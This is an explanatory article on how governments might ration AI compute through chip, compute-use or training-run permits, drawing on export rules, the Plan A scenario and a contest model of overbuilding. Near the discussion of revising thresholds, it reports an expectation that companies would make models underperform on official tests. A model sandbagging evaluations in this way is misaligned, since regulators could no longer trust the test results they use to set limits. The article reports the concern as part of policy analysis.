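# Allocation rules for government-controlled AI compute and training-run permits

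## What it means for a government to ration AI compute

A government rations a good when it limits the total that people may have and decides who gets it. Governments have long done this with radio spectrum, import licences and rights to emit carbon dioxide. They could also ration computing power for artificial intelligence, because they own the machines, because they license the chips, or because they want fewer attempts at building the most powerful AI systems. Officials would then have less to hand out than applicants want, so they would need an allocation rule, which is a procedure for deciding who gets a share. The rule can affect companies' behaviour as well as fairness, because a company that knows how officials will work out the shares can change what it builds, or what it claims, to get a bigger one.

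### Compute, capacity and training runs

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

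Capacity is the chips, buildings and power that a developer has installed and could use. Turning capacity into compute takes time. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days. A hundred days is about 8.6 million seconds, so the job uses roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would finish the same job in 50 days.

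The AI models at issue here are very large sets of adjustable numbers. In a training run, chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust those numbers to reduce errors in the model's predictions. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale any developer has reached. That scale is increasing quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Developers pay for this growth because more compute, along with more data and bigger models, lowers the error rate fairly smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably and sometimes in jumps.

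Where a training run begins and ends depends partly on the definition used. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long main stage, and leave out earlier trials and later fine-tuning on narrower data. Under the European Union's AI Act, the total instead includes compute for everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. An official issuing permits would have to choose one of these definitions, and the choice would affect how much compute is counted for a developer's model.

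The same chips also do inference, which is answering users' requests once the model is finished. One request needs little compute, but a popular model's requests can add up to far more than its training used. An outsider who knows the size of a data centre can therefore estimate what its owner could train, but can't infer much about what is being trained there.

### Why chips can be counted and withheld

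An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on four properties that more or less follow from this. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, and quantifiable because officials can measure computing power and check a developer's report of it. Lastly, very few firms control the key steps in making the chips.

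Few companies make advanced chips and computer memory. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Three main producers of computer memory remain, down from more than twenty in the 1990s. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. A government with power over a handful of companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply, and no rival supplier can quickly replace what it withholds.

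Sastry and colleagues list allocation as one way a government could use its control over compute, alongside monitoring developers and enforcing rules against them. By allocation they mean influencing who builds which AI systems, and when. A government might favour beneficial projects, spread access across countries, or change the overall pace of AI development. They offer these as options to examine, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

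Excludability looks like the weakest of the four properties in practice. A developer who cannot buy chips can rent them over a network from a data centre in another country. A model in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts rented foreign machines at about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, though the article calls its figures illustrative. Smuggling is another route. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. The US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist that month.

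One difficulty with counting operations is that each operation achieves more as methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, a developer under a fixed FLOP limit could, after one year, match results that previously required about two and a half times that much compute.

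### Thresholds and caps

Most laws that mention training compute use it as a threshold. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a stated amount of compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed another, which the governor vetoed. The duties attached to thresholds are typically reporting, testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the threshold as a simple filter to find the models that deserve a closer look.

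A threshold leaves the total open. Ten developers may cross it, or a hundred, and no developer's crossing takes anything away from another. A cap is a limit on the total amount of chips, compute or training runs that the government allows. To enforce a cap on training, the government would issue training-run permits, each authorising one run or a stated amount of training compute. If it allows twelve frontier runs a year and developers want thirty, eighteen runs do not happen, and somebody has to choose which. That is where an allocation rule comes in. (If developers want only nine, the cap does not bind and the official can give a permit to everyone who asks. So whether a cap needs an allocation rule at all depends on demand.)

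Licensing without a limit on the total falls somewhere between the two. An official who reviews licences one at a time needs grounds for approving or refusing each one, but never has to choose between two good applications, because approving one doesn't reduce what is available for the other. Much of what newspapers call the rationing of AI chips is licensing of this sort. It becomes rationing in the strict sense once there is a limit on the total, whether the government has announced one or officials merely keep one in mind.

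### Ways of dividing a cap, and the problem of overbuilding

Governments that ration other goods have used a fairly small stock of allocation rules, often in combination.

- In an auction, the permits go to whoever bids most for them.
- Under a merit rule, officials or expert reviewers rank the applicants by some test, such as the quality of the project or the developer's safety record, and work down the list.
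- A rule based on need gives more to applicants who show that they require more, or who could not otherwise get any.
- A rule based on capacity or past use gives larger shares to those who already have more machines, or who have used more compute before.
- A lottery draws the winners at random from everyone eligible.
- First come, first served means that officials approve applications in order of arrival until nothing is left.

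Each of these rules rewards developers for something, such as raising cash, writing good proposals, overstating their needs or applying early. A capacity rule rewards building, which can lead to overbuilding. A developer may build capacity that costs more than it is worth in use in order to raise its expected share of permits.

Suppose a government allows twelve training runs a year and divides them among developers in proportion to the chips they own. Two developers with 10,000 chips each get six runs apiece, and 10,000 chips are plenty for the work. If the first developer buys another 10,000, it owns two-thirds of the chips and gets eight runs. It benefits as long as the two extra runs are worth more to it than the chips cost. The second developer, now down to four runs, makes the same calculation and also buys 10,000 chips, which returns the split to six each. Together they have bought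 20,000 chips that they did not need for training, and the country still has twelve training runs a year.

The chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic led to something partly similar to overbuilding. Customers placed double orders to make sure of getting some supply. According to CNAS, manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated demand and ended up with excess capacity and heavy losses. Those manufacturers built too much by mistake, whereas a developer who overbuilds knows that the machines are surplus. When chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, the waste also goes beyond the money spent, because another user could have had each idle chip.

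### What governments ration in late 2026

Some governments allocate time on publicly owned or publicly funded computers, usually to researchers. The budgets can be small. Congress approved $30 million through fiscal year 2026 for the US National AI Research Resource, and CNAS compared that with private AI investment roughly 23,000 times as large.

Chip exports are the larger business, and the United States has come close to a textbook cap on them. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, while arms-embargoed countries, including China, could buy practically nothing. Each remaining country got a default allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP, a measure of chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Tom's Hardware's *US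 Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* equates that to 50,000 graphics processors, or 100,000 if the country's government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies that passed a security certification could get far more. The rest were served in order of application, and a law firm warned clients that they were competing with other importers for the national quota. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) called the arrangement a global rationing system. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

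A later draft would have come closer to charging for access by requiring foreign operators of very large clusters (200,000 or more top-end Nvidia chips) to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department dropped the draft in March 2026, within weeks of circulating it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

One quantity limit did become law. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, made it possible to license sales in China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer the newest, and of comparable products. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required exporters to certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The ceiling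 therefore moves with American sales. Exporters that stay below it still need BIS to approve each licence. Records that a congressional committee chair released in November, which Lau and colleagues summarise, list approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China.

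The most recent measure covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order.) It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which ChinaTalk equates to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny number compared with a frontier cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Machines that only run commercial recommender systems, the software that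 picks what a shopper or viewer sees next, are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is based in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other provisions tighten the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country allowances.

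The November rule's remote-access control requires a licence above a threshold but sets no total, so BIS could approve every application or none. ChinaTalk notes that BIS will review applications case by case, with no stated factors, and expects about a hundred more of them a year. Applications can also fail without being refused. Before the rule, BIS returned requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s without acting on them. Sellers, not the government, choose who gets the chips that a blocked buyer would have taken. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to newer chips that American firms had already ordered. TSMC already allocates capacity by past use. CNAS reports that it reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

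In June 2026 the US government also briefly decided who could use certain finished models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes.

As of early December 2026, no government is known to cap the number or size of training runs or sell permits for them, though a small or unannounced scheme might have gone unreported. Lau and colleagues describe chip provisions that could be added to the year-end US defence bill, but these would extend the controls on hardware. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing top-end chips or renting them remotely. Training permits exist only as proposals, so anyone predicting how developers would respond to them has to rely on economic theory, the programmes that allocate public machines, and what happened when governments rationed other things.

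## Choosing what to ration: installed chips, compute used or training runs

A government that caps AI development must choose whether to limit the chips developers install, the computing they do in a given period, or the training runs they carry out. Each option gives developers different reasons to build. There is no working permit scheme to study, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about how each option would work, plus one detailed scenario and the arguments it provoked.

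### How each permit affects building

The chip in the earlier example does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it runs all year. Suppose an official wants to limit a developer to 10^26 FLOP a year.

Under the first option, the official issues permits to install about 8,000 chips. The developer can't own more, so the cap limits capacity directly. Leaving a chip idle wastes a permit, so the developer will probably run its machines day and night. But the official can't limit training without limiting everything else. The developer uses the same chips to answer users' requests, run experiments and train new models, and it chooses the mix. It could use them all for one very large training run, which may be what the government hoped to prevent.

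Under permits for using compute, a developer gets an allowance of 10^26 operations for the year and may own any number of chips. Eight thousand chips would use up the allowance in twelve months, and 32,000 would do it in three. Finishing nine months sooner may be worth the price of 24,000 extra chips to a company racing its rivals. Afterwards the chips stand idle, unless the allowance covers only training and the company can earn money by using them for inference. A shorter accounting period would weaken the reason to buy the extra chips. If the official hands out a twelfth of the allowance each month, a developer gains little by finishing the month's computing in a week.

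The effect of a permit for one training run depends on whether it limits the run's size. If it doesn't, every extra chip allows a bigger run, so a developer with a scarce permit has a strong reason to add chips. A permit for one run of up to 10^26 FLOP removes that reason. The developer can still own any number of chips, perhaps to finish faster or because it hopes to win more permits next year or expects the cap to be lifted. As long as demand for inference is as strong as it was in 2026, few of those chips would sit unused for long.

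The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, names two main uses for compute that a limit on development frees up. Companies could serve customers with existing models or do research on making AI safe. The strictest option in the proposals, a temporary pause, could require companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. Any compute that customers didn't want would then stand idle. (Looser versions would set minimum shares for each use.)

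### Plan A's market in chip permits

The same group, the AI Futures Project, wrote the fullest account of a permit market for compute, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). It tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they naturally would.

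In the scenario, the two governments first take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. As AI-run industry takes off, the participating countries confine it to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year. Companies need permits to build either, and these are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*).

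In the story, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The chip cap is about 100,000 times the default allowance for a country under the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Companies still want more than the cap allows, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

Fourfold annual growth makes the sale of new permits matter far more than who owned the old chips. A company that held every chip in the country at the start, and bought no more, would own a quarter of them after one year and a sixteenth after two. If the cap rose by only a few per cent a year, the original owners would keep most of the capacity for decades. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe the limit as one doubling a year. They may mean economic growth, since they also report that GDP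 in the scenario grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33.

The governments pay out the permit revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend rises with compute production, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Fourfold yearly growth in the quantity of chips would explain only a 16-fold rise over those two years, but the dividend rises 64-fold, so something else must also be increasing it.

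Growiec and colleagues regard the arrangement as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies still own the machines, and only the proceeds are shared. They see one advantage over an ordinary tax in that a company must buy the permit before it builds, when evasion is harder. In their model of an economy where AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical machines, so a charge on chips keeps raising money while a tax on AI services raises less and less. The arrangement is like a tax in who gets the money, but it controls the total differently. A permit scheme fixes the number of chips and lets the price move, and a tax does the reverse.

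### Objections to the plan

Before any company can bid, countries have to divide the cap among themselves, and no split looks obviously right. A limit per head would give China about four times the American share. A limit based on what each country owns at signing would favour the United States in chips and China in robots, and it would reward both for rushing to install machines before they sign. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. A great deal of money would depend on these decisions, since 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each come to $16 trillion.

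The scenario has no formal procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that countries sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight over, and that neither government would give the other power over its economy without knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better design. He thought that case-by-case bargaining, with everyone able to see what the others were training, would still improve on the present. That may be true of bans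 on particular techniques, where both sides fear the same accident, but shares of a cap are harder to settle because whatever one country gains the other loses.

The permit price is also doubtful, and $200,000 may be too low for an economy growing that fast. If a robot did work worth $100,000 a year for five years and cost $50,000 to build and run, a bidder could pay up to $450,000 for a permit and break even. But 80 million robots competing for work would push down what each one earns. A scenario can't settle the price, and the price for robots is a poor guide to the price for chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that registration and inspections under the plan would make AI chips a few per cent more expensive. Where a cap binds, the buyer also pays for the permit, which could cost much more.

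Selling to the highest bidder could conflict with another of the plan's aims, avoiding concentrated power, because the richest company could keep buying. The group expects that under the plan about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. The plan relies on giving smaller countries a share of compute and making developers publish their methods to achieve that spread, which selling to the highest bidder wouldn't produce by itself.

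Much of this depends on how literally one should take the story. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the plan is worth pushing for but unlikely to happen. The permit market is best read as a worked example of capping chips, and it offers no evidence about what bidders would do.

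### Stockpiled compute and a deal that collapses

A limit on training that leaves developers free to buy chips is dangerous if it ends suddenly, because all the chips become available for training at once. A developer that had been using a tenth of its chips for training could increase its training compute tenfold without buying any more.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might come to improve itself, calls such a stockpile "dry tinder", and thezvi lists his worry among the reactions to Plan A. He argues that AI systems doing AI research need compute for their experiments, and a shortage of it might keep them from improving very fast. If a deal holds back AI's abilities while chip production keeps rising, there will be many more chips by the time AI reaches a given level of ability. If the deal then breaks down, compute will no longer be scarce, and the world could get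 a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI capability that it would have avoided without the deal.

Plan A is open to this objection even though it caps chips. Its cap is so high that only the separate ceiling on capability restrains training. Without that ceiling, billions of chips would be ready for use.

Part of the project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power if the deal failed, so neither could count on getting much use out of its stockpile. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether this would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether the evidence showed a dangerous AI project. A country whose economy depended less on chips might also gain by destroying everyone's chips.

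Another reply is that the risk may depend less on the speed of progress than on how well people understand AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) when rapid progress begins. Each year the deal lasts adds to that understanding, and people would still have some influence over how fast they went. This reply seems reasonable if the deal breaks down after ten productive years, but it is much weaker if the deal breaks down after two, with the extra chips installed and little learned. An official who expects a short-lived agreement therefore has more reason to ration chips, and to set the cap low enough to limit how many are installed.

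### Splitting one run into several

Officials who ration training runs have to decide what counts as one run. Suppose a developer needs a permit only for runs above 10^26 FLOP and wants to use 1.8 × 10^26. It can train a model with half that amount, save it, and resume from the saved copy a week later with the other half. Neither run needs a permit, and the finished model is probably about as good as if training had never paused. Developers already save copies regularly in case a machine fails, so stopping and restarting takes little extra effort.

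The official can respond by adding up all the compute that went into a model, much as the EU AI Act does for its threshold. The two halves then count as 1.8 × 10^26 and the developer needs a permit. But if a thousand small firms each adapt the same large model, the original's compute counts toward every adapted version, and every firm needs a frontier permit for a few days' work. The official will want to exempt small changes, and some developers will then split a large change into many small ones to avoid needing a permit.

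Developers can also divide the work so that no saved model passes from one run to the next. One model can write the practice problems that another trains on, even if the two belong to different companies. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for limits on compute use, but the same loopholes would exist under run permits. An outside firm could generate training data, or grade an AI's attempts at many tasks, and sell the output to the developer. The developer could also train on its own customers' conversations, or produce a large stock of data before the limit takes effect. The group suggests making companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, with auditors inside the companies to check. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

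Splitting a run across many small hidden sites is much harder than splitting it over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on scattered machines so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips.

If each permit covers one run of any size, developers have the opposite incentive, and a company planning two models would do better to combine them into one giant run. The simplest way to fix both problems is to have each permit state an amount of compute and to deduct what each run uses, so that developers gain nothing from the permit rules by splitting or combining runs. Officials would then be rationing compute rather than training runs.

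### Why a fixed limit loosens

If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as estimated, then after three years a developer could do with 10^26 FLOP what once took 1.6 × 10^27. To keep a compute cap equally tight in terms of results, the official would have to lower it by about 60 per cent every year.

Caps on chips loosen for the same reason. Caps that ignore chip performance also loosen whenever a faster chip comes out. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips but not for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason Plan A can't go on indefinitely. Once a few scattered machines are enough to train a dangerous model, neither country can check that the other is keeping its word.

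In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for halting all training above a set amount of compute. They expect any fixed threshold to go out of date soon, so they would have a panel of experts revise it regularly, under powers like those that let the European Commission update the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. The panel could give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues wouldn't use the tests as the main trigger for a halt, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They also want a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

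Lowering the limit would be harder with permits than with a threshold. A company that has paid for the right to use 10^26 FLOP will object when the official cuts it to 4 × 10^25 a year later. A revision rule based on test scores also gives developers a reason to hide their progress, because an efficient model lowers the limit for everyone, including its maker. The AI Futures Project expects some companies to make models underperform on official tests, but thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research for evidence of it.

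The choice of what to ration may change how fast algorithms improve, because researchers need compute to test new methods. A cap on chips or on all compute reduces the number of experiments they can run, while a cap on large training runs doesn't restrict those experiments and may free machines for them. Any of these caps also makes efficiency more valuable, since a developer who can't get more compute has to do more with what it has.

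Whether more efficient training is a good result depends on why the government wants a cap. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to reward efficiency. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, they argue that the industry's habit of using more resources has shut out academics and smaller companies and increased environmental harm. An official who shares those concerns would welcome training that uses less compute, but one who wants to slow frontier AI would see it as a way for developers to keep advancing under the cap.

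### What officials would have to measure

Chips are the easiest of the three to count. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell. The post compares this with how the United States treats addictive medicines. American export rules from January 2026 already require an outside laboratory to confirm that chips perform no better than reported. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

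However, a chip's official score, measured in operations per second, can mislead. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that it leaves out how fast a chip reaches its memory and how fast chips exchange data, both of which affect large training runs, but they consider those measures too complicated for a clear limit. A developer short of permits would therefore have good reason to look for chips that train models better than their scores suggest. Phones and ordinary computers are a more distant worry. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. If production of these devices were on course to double, the plan would have governments cap them too or have manufacturers redesign the chips.

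Measuring compute use requires recording what happens inside data centres. If only training counts, someone also has to distinguish training from inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues list tamper-proof limits built into the chips as one option, but concede that some of this hardware is not ready.

Closer monitoring also reduces privacy, while officials who only count chips don't need to see what people ask an AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A's equipment would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost all of these requests, in a world where most business and politics runs through AI. The scenario's author replied that the plan would still work if companies deleted the records of a much larger share of requests.

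### The three permits compared

| What the permit covers | Effect on capacity | Main ways round it | What officials must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing chips | Limits it directly, for inference as well as training | Hidden or foreign chips; chips that train better than their official score | How many chips exist, how fast they are and where they are |
| Using compute in a period | Sets no limit; extra chips let a developer finish sooner, though short periods reduce the gain | Having outside firms do part of the work, or doing it before the limit starts; relabelling training if only training counts | Operations done inside data centres, and their purpose if only training counts |
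| Carrying out one training run | Sets no limit; encourages building if the permit states no size | Splitting a run to stay under a size threshold; combining runs if size doesn't matter | Where a run begins and ends, how much compute it used, and which earlier models and data went into it |

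## Predicting how much capacity developers will build

When officials allocate permits in proportion to installed chips, developers can gain by buying chips they don't need, as the two companies in the earlier example did. That example didn't show when they would stop buying. A small model can predict this, but the prediction is only as good as the model's assumptions. The dollar figures in the model are hypothetical.

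### A contest for permits

Economists call this kind of situation a contest. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007), a survey of the field, defines a contest by its contenders, the prize, the costly actions the contenders take before the prize is allocated, and a function that turns those actions into chances of winning. Here the contenders are the developers, the prize is the permits, and the costly action is buying chips. The function gives each developer a share of the permits instead of a chance at all of them.

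Suppose the government issues permits to run A chips in total. There are n identical developers, and each gets permits in proportion to its share of all installed chips. A chip costs c. It does work worth v, which is more than c, if it has a permit, and does nothing otherwise. The developers decide simultaneously how many chips to buy, and K is the total.

While K is below A, every chip gets a permit and makes a profit, so developers keep buying. They may also keep buying past A. Suppose there are four developers, a cap of 1 million chips, a chip cost of $30,000 and a value in use of $90,000. If each developer owns 250,000 chips, every chip has a permit and society gains nothing from another chip. But a developer that buys one more raises its share of the permits and gains three-quarters of a permit from the other three developers, which is worth $67,500 to it, for a chip that cost $30,000.

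The gain shrinks as the total grows, because each new chip is a smaller fraction of it. To a developer that already owns k chips, one more brings about A(K − k)/K² extra permits. The developer stops buying when those permits are worth just what the chip costs:

v × A(K − k)/K² = c

Identical developers end up with equal numbers, so k is K/n. Putting that in and solving for K gives

K = A × v(n − 1)/(n × c)

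whenever this comes to more than A. (If it comes to less, developers build exactly A.) In the example K is 2.25 million. Each developer owns 562,500 chips and may run 250,000 of them. Altogether 1.25 million chips stand idle, and $37.5 billion has gone on buying them.

The developers would all make more money if they all built less. Each would make a profit of $15 billion if they all had 250,000 chips, compared with about $5.6 billion when they all have 562,500. But a developer that cut back to 250,000 while the others stayed at 562,500 would get only about 129,000 permits, and its profit would fall to $4.1 billion.

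More developers means more waste, as the same example shows with different numbers of them.

| Developers | Chips built | Chips idle | Spent on idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | none | nothing |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | $15 billion |
| 4 | 2.25 million | 1.25 million | $37.5 billion |
| 10 | 2.7 million | 1.7 million | $51 billion |
| Very many | 3 million | 2 million | $60 billion |

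In the last row, developers spend $90 billion on chips, the full value of the permits. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) gives the same result for Bitcoin mining, where miners' total spending equals the total reward if they all have the same costs and anyone can join.

Cheaper chips would not reduce the waste, because four developers together spend three-quarters of what the permits are worth, whatever a chip costs. If the price fell to $15,000, they would buy 4.5 million chips for the same $67.5 billion. The million chips they use would cost less, so the waste would rise to $52.5 billion.

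### Selling the permits before anyone builds

An official could instead auction the million permits before the developers buy any chips. A permit lets a developer turn a $30,000 chip into $90,000 of work, so it is worth up to $60,000. If the four developers bid competitively, the price will end up near $60,000. Each winner then buys only one chip per permit, because an extra chip would not bring another permit. K therefore equals A, and no chips sit idle.

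The government collects $60 billion from a competitive auction. This is more than the $37.5 billion developers spend on idle chips under the capacity rule, but the government can spend the auction revenue, whereas the $37.5 billion is wasted on chips that sit idle. Developers still have good reason to lobby for the capacity rule, because it leaves them with $22.5 billion between them, while the auction leaves them with almost nothing.

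Developers don't overbuild here because chips no longer affect how many permits they get. If the official gave each developer 250,000 permits for free before anyone built, capacity would again be 1 million and the developers would keep the whole $60 billion.

### Making capacity count for less

Officials may want to keep some link between permits and capacity, perhaps because permits are useless to a company without chips. They could weaken the link by raising each developer's chip count to a power r before calculating shares. A developer with k chips then gets a share of the permits equal to k^r divided by the sum of every developer's k^r. If r is 1, this is the ordinary proportional rule, and if r is 0, every developer gets the same share. If r is 0.5, a developer with four times as many chips as a rival gets twice as many permits.

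The steps that led to the first formula now give

K = r × A × v(n − 1)/(n × c)

so halving r halves the total, until it reaches A. Overbuilding disappears when r is no more than n × c/((n − 1) × v), which is 0.44 in the example. At r = 0.5 the developers would still build 125,000 chips too many.

To choose r, the official needs to know v, the value of a permitted chip, but developers have little reason to report it honestly. v also changes. If it doubled to $180,000, the safe value of r would fall to 0.22, and if the official left r at 0.44, developers would build 2 million chips. Setting r lower leaves more room for error, but any r below 1 makes it profitable for a developer to pose as several smaller companies. At r = 0.44, one of the four developers could split its 250,000 chips between two subsidiaries and raise its share of the permits from 25 to about 33 per cent. Officials would have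 to trace ownership and count related companies together.

An r above 1 is worse, and officials could end up with one by accident. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, point out that economies of scale have the same effect as a higher exponent. If a developer can double its order for 87 per cent more money, a rule that is proportional on paper works as though r were about 1.1. They prove that with r above 1, every developer who takes part must have a share of at least 1 − 1/r. At most about ten developers can therefore take part when r is 1.1, and at most two when r is 2. Hartley (2001) finds that increasing returns typically also produce several possible equilibria, so officials couldn't be sure which to expect.

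The limiting case is a rule that gives everything to whoever has built the most. Economists call it an all-pay auction, because losers don't get their money back, and contestants on average spend the entire value of the prize. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, treat that as a good design, since the organisers in their model want as much effort as possible from the contestants, as an employer might from its sales staff. They find that organisers competing for contestants still do well to choose such demanding contests. Much of contest theory takes this view, and an official who wants less building has to read its advice in reverse. (A government that mainly wants data centres within its borders might not.)

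### When developers differ

Arnosti and Weinberg's model of Bitcoin describes mathematically the same contest. The Bitcoin network pays a reward about every ten minutes to whoever solves a puzzle, and miners win in proportion to their computing power. When miners add machines, the network makes the puzzles harder, so the total reward stays the same and each new machine mostly takes income from existing ones.

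When costs differ, a small cost advantage can greatly increase a developer's share of the permits. Arnosti and Weinberg show that no developer builds if its cost is above a cut-off, c\*, and that a developer with a lower cost, c, gets a share of 1 − c/c\*. The cut-off is set so that the shares add up to one. Suppose one of the four developers pays $24,000 a chip, 20 per cent less than the others. Then c\* is $38,000, and that developer gets 37 per cent of the permits while each of the others gets 21 per cent. Total capacity rises slightly, to about 2.4 million chips.

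Suppose instead that three developers pay $30,000 and the fourth faces a higher price. If that price is $45,000 or more, the fourth builds nothing and gets no permits, even though it could make $45,000 of profit from each permitted chip. A capacity rule can therefore shut out newcomers that haven't yet negotiated good prices, even if it doesn't explicitly exclude them.

Bitcoin mining did become concentrated. When Arnosti and Weinberg wrote, four mining pools produced more than half of all blocks, the batches of transactions for which miners earn rewards. Pools combine machines from many owners, so this figure overstates how concentrated ownership was, but the paper also cites an estimate that eleven large organisations controlled over half of the world's mining power. This concentration is consistent with the model but doesn't prove that the reward rule caused it.

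Developers may also differ in how much they earn from a permit. If one earns $112,500 from each permitted chip and the others earn $90,000, it competes as if its chips were 20 per cent cheaper, and again gets 37 per cent of the permits. In an auction it would outbid the others for all of them, as long as its earnings per chip didn't fall as it got more permits. Under the capacity rule, without resale, 63 per cent of the permits go to developers who earn $22,500 less from each. This reduces total earnings by about $14 billion, on top of the money spent on idle chips.

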